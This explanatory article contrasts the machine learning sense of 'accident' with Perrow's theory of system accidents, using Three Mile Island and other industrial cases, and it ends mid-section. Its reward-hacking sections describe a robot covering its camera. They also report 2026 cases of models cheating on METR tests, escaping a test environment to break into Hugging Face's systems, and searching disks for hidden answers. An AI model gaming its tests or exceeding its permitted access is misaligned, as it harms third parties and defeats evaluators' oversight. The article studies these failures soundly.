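# What "accident" means in machine learning safety and in organizational accident theory

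## Two technical meanings of an everyday word

In ordinary English, an accident is a harmful event that nobody intended. Researchers in two fields have given the word narrower meanings. Machine learning researchers, who study programs that learn from examples, use it for harm caused by a mistake in the goal engineers set for such a program or in how they trained it. Sociologists and safety scientists, who study power plants, aircraft and hospitals, speak of a "system accident" when several failures, often small ones, combine in a way nobody anticipated. The machine learning meaning goes back to a 2016 paper and the sociological one to a 1984 book. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on both literatures and do not always make clear which meaning they intend.

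### What the everyday word suggests

Someone who calls an event an accident may be suggesting that nobody intended the harm, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody is to blame for it. Often all three are true, so people easily confuse them. *J L Austin on excuses*, an essay on the philosopher, contains an example in which they differ. A man digs a trench in the road to carry rainwater to his geraniums, and somebody is hurt in it. He did not intend that, and he may truthfully say that it never crossed his mind. He is still responsible, because anyone who digs up a public road ought to think about the traffic.

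Small changes to the story give other combinations. If a neighbor warned the man that a cyclist would fall in, he foresaw the harm but still did not want it. If a road crew digs the same trench to mend a water main and puts up barriers and lamps, its managers may foresee from past years that a few drivers will hit the barriers anyway. They do not intend any of these crashes, and most people would not blame them for the next one.

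Surveys suggest that most people understand an "accident" as unintended but preventable. Girasek (1999), *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, reported a telephone survey that asked 943 adults in the United States what they usually think when they hear the word. Ninety-four percent took it to mean that nobody caused the event on purpose, and 71% thought that nobody could have predicted it. Yet 83% thought that somebody could have prevented it, and only 26% associated it with fate. The response rate was 35%, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but later evidence supports the result on prevention. Girasek (2023), *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries and found that between 56% and 89% of respondents regarded the events as preventable even though the questions used the word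 "accident".

An event can be both preventable and unpredictable, which Girasek attributed to scale. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people in a large population will drown next year, but not who they will be. A fence around a swimming pool prevents drownings even though no one knows which child it will save.

Blame was part of the dispute that prompted the survey, though the survey contained no question about it. Many injury-prevention professionals wanted to drop the word "accident" because they thought it made injuries sound like fate, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration banned its employees from using it in official communication. Girasek worried that people who hear that injuries are preventable might blame the injured. Campaigners in Arizona had noticed that the public often regarded the parents of young drowning victims as incompetent and uncaring.

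### How engineers train a learning system

In AI research, a *model* is a computer program that takes in an input and produces an output. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that these programs are often created automatically by learning from data. For example, a model that reads handwritten numbers takes in a picture and produces a number. Engineers collect *training data*, in this case many thousands of pictures, each labeled with the right answer, and the model learns from them what a 5 looks like without a programmer having to describe it.

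The model contains a great many adjustable values, called *weights*, which set how strongly one step of the calculation affects the next. The training procedure runs a picture through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next picture. The largest current models also learn this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Their first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples.

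A computer can reduce "error" only if it is defined as an exact quantity. The *objective function* is the quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. For the number reader, it might be the average number of mistakes per hundred pictures. Engineers choose the objective function, and a concern that they leave out of both it and the training data has no influence on the result. If a missed decimal point counts no more than a misread house number, training won't prioritize decimal points, even though missing one on a prescription could kill somebody.

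Many tasks have no list of right answers, so engineers often use *reinforcement learning*. The model produces some behavior and receives a *reward*, a number that is positive for what the designers want and negative for what they do not want. Training makes highly rewarded behavior more frequent, and the objective function is the total reward. Chatbot developers use this method after the first stage of training. In one common version, people judge the model's answers, and the answers they prefer get higher rewards.

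An AI *agent* acts for itself, whereas a model that only answers questions leaves the acting to its users. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and change its surroundings, for instance by creating files or passing work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight.

### Components, systems, failures and hazards

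The word "system" also causes confusion, because the two fields differ on what a system includes. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a user interface or a filter that blocks harmful content. In this sense, ChatGPT is a system and the models inside it are only parts of it.

Safety engineers usually draw the boundary much wider. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding dangers in a design, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a *system* as a set of *components* that work together toward a common goal. A component can be a valve, a program, a person, or a smaller system (a subsystem) with components of its own. The analyst chooses the boundary, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around whatever the designers have some control over. An entire AI system may therefore be one component of a hospital ward, alongside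 the nurses, the drug cupboard and the rules for handing over a shift.

A component *fails* when it does not do what its requirements demand. A *hazard* is a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The loss can be of anything the people concerned value, from a life to a space mission. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state, but whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers do not control. Under this definition, Leveson and Thomas treat a brake failure as one possible cause of a hazard, not as a hazard itself. The hazard is that the vehicle no longer keeps a safe distance from obstacles.

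Things can go wrong even when nothing has failed. One of the handbook's examples involves car ferries on the coast of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Each device had worked as its makers required, and Leveson and Thomas blame the design of the whole system, which made no allowance for ferries.

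The sociologist Charles Perrow uses "failure" more loosely. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists six places where failures can occur: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. By his count, the ferry jam involved a design failure. A safety engineer may therefore write that "no component failed" in the same event that a sociologist describes as a failure of design.

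### The two definitions

Machine learning researchers use *machine learning accident* to mean unintended and harmful behavior of a learning system that results from a wrong objective function or from faults in its training. The definition comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

A *system accident* happens when two or more failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and nobody immediately understands. It is *tightly coupled* if it has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Sociologists and safety scientists use Perrow's term "system accident" and also his term "normal accident", which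 reflects his view that such accidents, though rare, are inevitable in these systems.

Each definition keeps a different part of the word's everyday meaning, since Amodei and colleagues require the harm to be unintended and Perrow requires the interaction to be unanticipated. Perrow tends to play down blame, writing that in the typical system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong", whereas Amodei and colleagues leave more room for it by listing carelessness about the learning process among the causes.

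### A wrong dose

An invented case shows how differently the two kinds of researcher would approach an accident. A mail-order pharmacy has automated its refills. A scanner photographs each paper prescription, a model reads the drug and the dose, a checking program compares the dose with the patient's record, and a robot packs the tablets. A pharmacist looks at any order the model marks as doubtful. One evening the pharmacy sends a box of 5-milligram tablets to a woman who takes half a milligram of a blood thinner each day. The hazard at that point is a sealed box of the wrong strength on its way to a patient. She does not notice that the tablets are a different color, and a few days later she is in the hospital with internal bleeding.

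A machine learning researcher would ask what the pharmacy had trained the model to do. Suppose the engineers used reinforcement learning, with one point for every order the model read correctly without help, minus one point for every order it misread, and zero for marking an order as doubtful. That evening the decimal point in the woman's prescription was barely visible, and the model calculated a 60% chance that the dose was 5 milligrams. A guess at those odds scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, and asking the pharmacist scores zero, so training had favored guessing whenever the odds were better than even. The engineers wanted safe refills, but the objective function they wrote rewarded speed and penalized a tenfold overdose no more than the wrong brand of antacid.

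A safety scientist would ask which failures combined. The patient database had broken down at six o'clock. To keep orders from piling up, the checking program accepted any dose within the normal adult range when it found no patient record, and 5 milligrams is within that range. The breakdown had also pushed the building's data traffic onto a slow backup line, which made the scanner send coarser pictures. The doctor had written the dose as ".5", with no zero in front, and the decimal point almost vanished in the coarse picture. The same breakdown had made the dose hard to read and disabled the comparison that would have caught the misreading. Nobody at the pharmacy knew that the scanner and the check could go wrong together, and the van left before the database was running again. Perrow lists hospital procedures, medical equipment and software failures among the newer candidates for this sort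 of accident.

Both answers are correct for the same box of tablets, but they lead to different repairs. The machine learning researcher would change the reward. If the model lost 100 points for a misread dose instead of one, guessing would be worthwhile only when its reading was more than 99% likely to be right, and it would learn to send the blurred prescription to the pharmacist. The safety scientist could leave the model as it is, give the scanner its own line, and have the checking program hold every order for which it finds no record.

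## The 2016 definition: harm from wrong objectives and faulty training

Writers on AI used the word "accident" long before Amodei and colleagues defined it in June 2016. They mostly meant cases where a machine pursues a goal people gave it and produces a result nobody wanted. The 2016 paper narrowed this idea to mistakes that machine learning researchers could study in the systems they already had.

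### The word before 2016

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the word "accident" in his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's science fiction story *True Names*. Minsky expected programmers to stop writing step-by-step instructions and to express their intentions instead, leaving the details to intelligent programs. He warned that the wider a servant's choice of means, "the more we expose ourselves to possible accidents", because people may find out too late that the servant misinterpreted their goals. He compared this to the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods.

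A few lines later, Minsky used the word differently when he warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for programs that make themselves more powerful to put their goals ahead of ours. Here the accident is the designer's mistake, whereas in the earlier passage it is the harm that users suffer. The 2016 definition connects the two, since it counts a harm as an accident when a mistake by the designers causes it. Minsky wasn't trying to define a term. His own version of the text, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), has "accidents and incidents" in the earlier passage, with no distinction between them.

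The next well-known use is attributed to Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. In 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a proposed center for the study of risks to human survival. In the announcement, Tallinn's friend, the philosopher Huw Price, recalled him saying that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from "an AI accident" than from cancer or heart disease. Price (2013) retold the story with small differences in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. There, the conversation took place in a taxi "the summer before last", which would be 2011, and Tallinn considered the two equally likely. Tallinn later quoted this account in a document of his own, so he presumably accepted it, but the word may still be Price's. Neither version explains what sort of accident Tallinn feared, though Price gives a hint in the announcement by comparing humanity's position to that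 of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their surroundings, even though humans aren't hostile to them.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey by a charity evaluator, used the word to classify dangers, dividing them into "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents". It described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a discussion of one kind of accident risk. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a factory gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the AI converts the Earth into paperclips. GiveWell added that the AI in such a scenario would be precisely and intensely pursuing a goal that its programmers had got wrong, and would not have misunderstood anybody. This mechanism differs from Minsky's misinterpreted wishes and is closer to the 2016 definition.

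The same survey also includes a concern closer to Perrow's. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student advising GiveWell's sister organization, the Open Philanthropy Project, suggested that people might lose the ability to understand or intervene in increasingly complex and opaque automated systems. GiveWell's example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged suddenly and automated trading had consequences nobody anticipated. Steinhardt later co-wrote the 2016 paper with five others, but its definition of an accident does not include this concern.

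Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set out the classification more fully in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished "accident risks" from "misuse risks" and from other risks, including unemployment and inequality. He attributed accidents to mismatches between the goals programmers intend and the goals they formally specify, to AI systems' failure to notice that their circumstances have changed, and to "other technical problems". He also described an institutional cause, writing that if institutions ended up "racing" to deploy powerful systems, there would be a significant risk that they would not take sufficient precautions.

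*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared the following month. Karnofsky welcomed it in a short note that described its subject as "accident risk in AI systems" and mentioned that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of the Open Philanthropy Project. The paper includes counterparts to both of his specific technical causes. Its definition does not mention competition between institutions, although a race would be an obvious reason for engineers to be careless. A reader who knew only the 2016 paper could easily think AI accidents had always been a purely technical subject.

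### Safety research without superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues do not say why they chose the word "accident", but they do explain why they described accident risk in terms of practical problems with current methods. Public discussion of accidents, they write, had focused on extreme scenarios such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. They thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation.

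The word "accident" suited this purpose because an accident can be of any size. A researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could work on accidents without changing that view. The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office, and most of the harm it does is on the scale of a broken vase. In their conclusion, Amodei and colleagues call small accidents "a very concrete threat" and say that the risk of larger ones is harder to gauge. Karnofsky, by contrast, had said that the risks he described did not apply to the AI systems of his day.

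The drawback of this flexibility was that the same term now covered both a broken vase and the end of humanity, so someone who accepted the evidence for small accidents might seem to have accepted the argument for enormous ones. Amodei and colleagues did think that the underlying problems were the same and would become more important as AI improved, but that is a claim about machine learning and needs its own evidence.

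The paper also notes that harmful and unexpected results arise in "almost any engineering discipline". Its survey of related work covers engineers who had mathematically verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system and researchers who worry about the distant future, but not the sociologists and safety scientists who had studied accidents in organizations for decades.

### Three wordings in one paper

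Amodei and colleagues define an accident differently in three places. In the abstract, it is unintended harmful behavior that can result from "poor design of real-world AI systems". In the introduction, the behavior emerges when engineers specify the wrong objective function, "are not careful about the learning process", or make other implementation errors related to machine learning. In Section 2, an accident is a situation in which a designer had a certain task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system "designed and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results".

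The difference does not matter for most of the paper's examples, but it does in the following invented cases, which all involve the cleaning robot.

| Event | Abstract: poor design | Introduction: machine learning errors | Section 2: the designer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel motor jams and the robot runs over someone's foot. The stop button is on its underside, where nobody can reach it. | Accident | Not an accident | Accident |
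| A supplier puts the wrong label on a bottle, and the robot mops with a chemical that makes the staff ill. | Not an accident | Not an accident | Accident |
| The reward ignores vases. The makers know from tests that the robot will break one about once a month, and they sell it anyway. | Accident | Accident | Not an accident, because they expected it |
| A robot still in training pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet. | Accident | Accident | Not an accident, because nobody has deployed it yet |

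The three definitions in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are probably not meant as rivals. The description in section 2 begins "very broadly", and it can hardly be meant to exclude harm during training, which is one of the paper's five problems. But the definitions cover different events. Under the section 2 wording, the supplier's mistake with the label counts as an accident, as would many of the events that safety scientists study. The introduction's wording excludes the mistake because nothing was wrong with the objective or the training. The term "machine learning accident" is based on the introduction's wording, which fits the research program best because a machine learning researcher can do something about a bad objective function but very little about a supplier's labels.

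OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the paper on the day it was published, gave a fourth wording. It explained preventing accidents as ensuring that AI systems "do what people actually want them to do". This wording doesn't mention harm, so a robot leaving dust in one corner would be an accident under it, though few people would call it one.

### Where the process can go wrong

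Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the designers' work went wrong. The designers may have written the wrong objective function. They may know the right one, or at least have a way to judge results, but find it impractical to use often. Or they may have the right objective and still get bad behavior because the training data were poor or the model was too simple to learn what it needed. Five research problems fall under these three categories.

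Two of them concern wrong objectives. The problem of *negative side effects* arises when an objective covers one task and leaves out everything else. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designers could subtract points for broken vases, but they can't list everything in an office that a robot might damage. A general penalty for changing the surroundings would avoid the need for a list, but it is hard to define. If the robot loses points whenever the office differs from how it looked in the morning, it can avoid losing points by stopping employees from moving their own chairs. The designers could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that the robot isn't penalized for changes the employees would have made anyway. But doing nothing can itself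 be dangerous, for example when the robot is halfway up a staircase with a heavy box.

In *reward hacking*, the objective function has an easy solution that scores well but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its vision. If it is rewarded for how much bleach it uses, because that normally goes along with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also mention an automated design search that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC. They argue that such results have general causes and shouldn't be blamed on incompetent designers. For example, a robot's cameras show it only part of the office, so its designers have to reward some imperfect sign of cleanliness. A more complicated robot has more ways to produce that sign without making the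 office clean.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training a system when its true objective takes too long to evaluate every time. The best test of the robot's work might be whether the people in the office would be happy with it after inspecting it for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and put aside a stray phone, but it can't ask about every object. Amodei and colleagues suggest training in which the robot sees its true reward only occasionally and has to learn which easily observed signs predict it. The amount of visible dirt may predict it well most of the time. Pushing dirt under a rug would gain the robot nothing in the long run, as long as the occasional inspections are thorough enough to find it.

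The last two problems can arise even with a correct objective. A learning system has to try actions whose results it does not know, and *safe exploration* means doing so without disaster. The robot should experiment with different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. When the dangers are few and familiar, engineers can program the system to avoid them. A robot helicopter, for instance, can have a fixed rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is much harder for a system that runs a power grid, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

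*Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets later. A robot that learned to clean on factory floors may ruin an office carpet with harsh chemicals, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen one before. Amodei and colleagues worry especially about errors that a model makes with full confidence, since these give nobody a reason to check. In their own work on speech recognition, they had seen systems trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones, often with high confidence in the wrong transcription.

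The same broken vase could belong under any of several headings. The reward may have ignored vases, or inspectors may have checked for breakages too rarely for the robot to learn from them. The robot may have been trying out a new stroke of the mop, or it may have trained only in offices without vases. An investigator therefore has to classify a machine learning accident from the reward, the training data and the record of how the system learned, rather than from the damage.

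### A robot that covers its camera

A small calculation shows why reward hacking is hard to prevent by design. Suppose the robot works for 100 steps and gets 1 point for each step in which its camera detects no mess. Cleaning up a coffee spill takes 10 steps, so the robot gets 90 points for the remaining steps. Hanging a cloth over the camera takes 1 step, so it gets 99. A robot that has tried both will therefore learn to cover the camera.

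No part of this robot is broken. The camera correctly detects no visible mess, the motors work, and training has found the highest-scoring behavior. If an employee slips on the coffee and breaks a wrist, the fall is a machine learning accident. The robot has still hacked its reward if nobody slips and a janitor wipes up the spill the next morning, but this is hardly an accident because it caused hardly any harm.

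More training would not help, because the robot has already learned its objective perfectly. A less capable robot may look safer, because if it never tried the cloth, it would keep cleaning and pass every test. Karnofsky had made this point a month before the paper, using the example of a system that tampers with its own reward sensor. The system might start tampering only once it was sophisticated enough to discover how, perhaps after it had passed its tests and been deployed where more was at stake.

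The obvious repairs work only in part:

- A penalty of 10 points for covering the camera brings that option down to 89, and cleaning wins. But turning to face a blank wall also takes 1 step and still earns 99.
- A cap of 90 points on the total makes cleaning and covering equal, which gives the robot no reason to prefer the cloth and no reason to avoid it.
- Paying 1 point for each mess the robot cleans up removes the advantage of not looking. An honest robot then earns 1 point for the coffee. A robot that afterwards keeps tipping over a wastebasket (1 step) and cleaning up again (10 steps) can fit in eight more rounds and earn 9.

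Inspection works better. Suppose a person sometimes checks the floor at the end of the day and deducts 50 points if the coffee is still there. If the chance of a check is *p*, covering the camera scores 99 − 50*p* on average, which is less than 90 whenever *p* is above 0.18, so checking one day in five is enough. The hope behind scalable oversight is that a few time-consuming judgments can stop a system from gaming a measure that is easy to compute. This depends on the inspector finding the coffee, so a robot that learned to slide a rug over the stain would score 99 points again.

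### Reward hacking in 2026

In 2016, most examples of reward hacking came from toy problems, video games and thought experiments. By 2026, it had become a practical problem for people who test AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that determined its score.

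METR was trying to measure the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and it cautioned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The harm was a spoiled measurement, which is serious for METR, but most people would hesitate to call it an accident.

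A case in July had a clear victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack, in an isolated environment and without the safeguards that normally block hacking. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the surrounding software, used it to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the test solutions from its database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and as going to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

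Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, classed this as reward hacking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Nolan that the models had followed the goal they were given in an unexpected way and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". On this reading, the models resemble the robot with the cloth over its camera, because the test rewarded correct solutions and stealing them was one way to get them.

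The break-in was unintended and harmed someone, but it counts as a machine learning accident under the 2016 definition only if we assume that earlier training had taught the models to get answers by any available route. We need that assumption because training is what maximizes an objective function, and OpenAI describes a test and doesn't mention training on its results.

Some evidence for that kind of explanation comes from other models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models from six developers other than OpenAI 20 hard repair tasks from three large software projects. Gui had removed the answers from the environment and cut off the internet, but nearly every model searched for them anyway. The models typically began with an honest attempt. When it stalled, they searched the project's history for the later fix, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of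 the disk. Gui's explanation is that they had learned to do this in training environments where developers had left the answers by mistake, so a model that found the fix would have passed the tests and collected the reward. Gui could see the habit of searching in the logs but had no access to the models' training, and so could not confirm where the habit came from. The tasks were also chosen to be hard enough to provoke cheating, so the results are not a good measure of how often it happens in ordinary work.

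Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told Nolan in July that rule-breaking of this sort was becoming more common as models improved, but developers have had some success against it. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with results from a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test measures whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

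That is a large improvement on one test, but it is harder to know how far it extends. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Experiments with other models support this caution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests in 21 text games with planted opportunities to cheat, where a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict what it did in another. The rate of cheating varied widely even among games with the same type of planted bug.

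## Perrow's system accident: failures that interact

Charles Perrow studied accidents in which no single fault explains the harm. A robot that covers its own camera is a different case, because its only fault is the reward, which its designers can change. Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, then set out his idea in an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). His book *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) extended the idea to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and other technologies.

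### Parts, incidents and accidents

Perrow divides a system into four levels. The lowest level is the *part*, such as a valve. Parts that do one job together form a *unit*, such as a steam generator. Several units make up a *subsystem*, such as the cooling circuit that includes the steam generator. The *system* is the whole plant, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems.

He uses these levels to decide what counts as an accident. Piccard (2011), in *Book Review Normal Accidents*, gives the criteria: the event is unintended and unfortunate, it does more than trivial damage to people or objects, and it affects how the system works. If the disruption stays within a part or a unit, Perrow calls it an *incident*, even if the plant has to shut down for a while. If it reaches a subsystem or the whole system, it is an *accident*. (Recent AI laws use "incident" in another sense, for a harmful event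 that a company has to report.)

In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail in an expected sequence, whereas the failures in a system accident interact in a way nobody anticipated. Both kinds begin with the failure of a part, and both can happen in the same plant. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of sheet metal came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The builders had added the metal late, as a safety device, and left it off the blueprints. Perrow still classed this as a component failure accident, because everything after the blockage happened as an engineer would expect.

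Perrow estimated that system accidents are a small minority even in nuclear power. US plants reported roughly 3,000 events a year, and he thought 90% of them were incidents. He estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining 300 or so were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

Failures can start in any of Perrow's six places, from a plant's design to its environment, but he thought investigators were too quick to blame the operators. In *Accidents, Normal*, he points out that blaming them is cheapest for the company, since it can retrain an operator but might have to rebuild a badly designed plant.

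### Connections nobody planned

One of Perrow's examples, which Collins quotes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, begins with a coffee maker on an airliner flying over Iowa at night. Insulation had rubbed off some of the wires in a bundle behind it. Normally a fuse would have dealt with the short circuit, but one wire touched the coffee maker, which sent a much larger current through the bundle and burned the insulation off other wires. A circuit breaker in the luggage compartment should have opened but did not, although it worked in later tests. Some of the wires led to the cockpit, so no warning lights came on. The crew landed an overweight plane without flaps or reverse thrust, the brakes caught fire and failed, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

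The coffee maker had no role in flying the plane, and it affected the warning lights only because the wires happened to pass behind it. Perrow calls this a *complex interaction*, and such interactions make a system interactively complex. They commonly arise when parts are physically close or when one component serves two subsystems. A chemical plant may save fuel by using the waste heat from one stage of production to warm another, but if the heat exchanger fails, it disrupts both stages and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. Complexity also grows when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect measurements, or when nobody fully understands the process.

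A *linear interaction* is either part of the expected production sequence or easy to see. If a crane's cable snaps while its load is hanging over a boiler, the operator knows at once what will happen. Nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but *Normal Accidents* treats the interaction as linear because it is easy to understand.

Complex interactions can also mislead people who arrive later to help. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the crew felt only a slight jar. Oil leaked into the pump room, seeped past a seal into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. When trained firefighters boarded the ship and opened a door, they met a series of explosions from three nearly empty gas cylinders. The crew had stored the cylinders behind the door, which was a sensible place under normal conditions. The firefighters concluded that the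 oil was still giving off explosive gas, although that gas had gone, and gave up on that part of the ship.

Perrow regards linear and complex systems as differing only in degree. Most interactions in every system are linear, and Piccard suggests that in vulnerable systems perhaps 90% are linear instead of 99%. "Complex" does not mean technically advanced. Perrow describes universities as complex and the production of fighter planes as linear, though far from simple.

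### Coupling, and the chart

Complex interactions are less dangerous when there is time to sort them out. Perrow lists four features of tightly coupled systems. Their processes can't be delayed, their steps have to happen in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the result, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The staff will have little chance to improvise during an emergency, so designers have to provide the safeguards in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can often find a substitute on the spot.

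Coupling and complexity are separate properties, so Perrow used them as the two axes of a chart. Some of his placements are as follows:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, mining |

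A dam is tightly coupled because when one component gives way, nobody can stop it from bringing down others. But engineers can understand what is happening even if they can't prevent it, so Perrow calls a dam's collapse a component failure accident. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university is full of unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it has plenty of slack. If a teacher is ill, someone else can take the class, and if a dean makes a bad decision, the university can delay or reverse it. Only the systems in the top right corner, of which nuclear plants are the most extreme case, combine unexpected interactions with little time to recover.

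A system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep planes in separate, narrow lanes, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. According to *Accidents, Normal*, most systems that began in the dangerous corner have since moved out of it.

A system's place on the chart also depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. In 1980 an oil rig on Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drilled into a salt mine beneath the lake, which drained through the hole within hours. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents* adds that the whirlpool swallowed barges, a tug and 65 acres of gardens, although nobody died. Each company blamed the other. A chart with separate entries for drilling and mining could have put neither in the dangerous corner. Perrow called the event an "eco-system accident", in which the system turns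 out to be larger than anyone running it had thought.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water under such high pressure that it did not boil. This water gave up its heat to a second circuit, where other water turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, regulated the pressure in the first circuit. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reproduces the presidential commission's account of what happened on March 28, 1979, when four things went wrong within about 13 seconds:

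1. Just after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that supplied the second circuit stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air line that controlled some valves. The same kind of leak had occurred at least twice before. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but radioactive decay in the core went on producing about 6% of the reactor's normal heat.
2. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because a valve was closed on each of their two lines. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights that would have alerted the operators. Nobody knows why they missed the other.
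3. A relief valve had opened to lower the rising pressure in the first circuit. It should have closed again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and the reactor began losing its cooling water.
4. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the relief valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

Each of these failures was manageable by itself. If only the main pumps had stopped, the emergency pumps would have replaced them. If the relief valve had stuck open and the panel had shown it, the operators could have closed a second valve behind it. A light that did not show the valve's true position would have done no harm if the valve had worked. Together, the failures left the operators with a leak they did not know about. The commission concluded that if the relief valve had closed, or if the operators had known it was open, the event would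 have been "little more than a minor inconvenience" for the company.

Of the four, the closed valves on the emergency lines contributed least to the accident. An operator opened them after eight minutes. By then more than 100 alarms had gone off, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The commission found that the delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

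The operators were also watching the water level in the pressurizer, which kept rising. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure and might damage the system. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first circuit. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water around the core then began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising even though the reactor was losing water.

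Perrow calls the operators' indications "correct, but misleading". The light correctly showed that the power was off, and the gauge correctly showed a high level in the pressurizer. But the operators needed to know whether the relief valve had closed and whether water covered the core, and neither instrument measured that. There was no gauge for the water over the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that a gauge had seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation.

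The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Someone then had the second valve closed, but it is still unclear who. One operator once testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and more than half of it eventually melted. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one-sixth of a chest X-ray, and no health effects were detectable.

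### Had nobody anticipated it?

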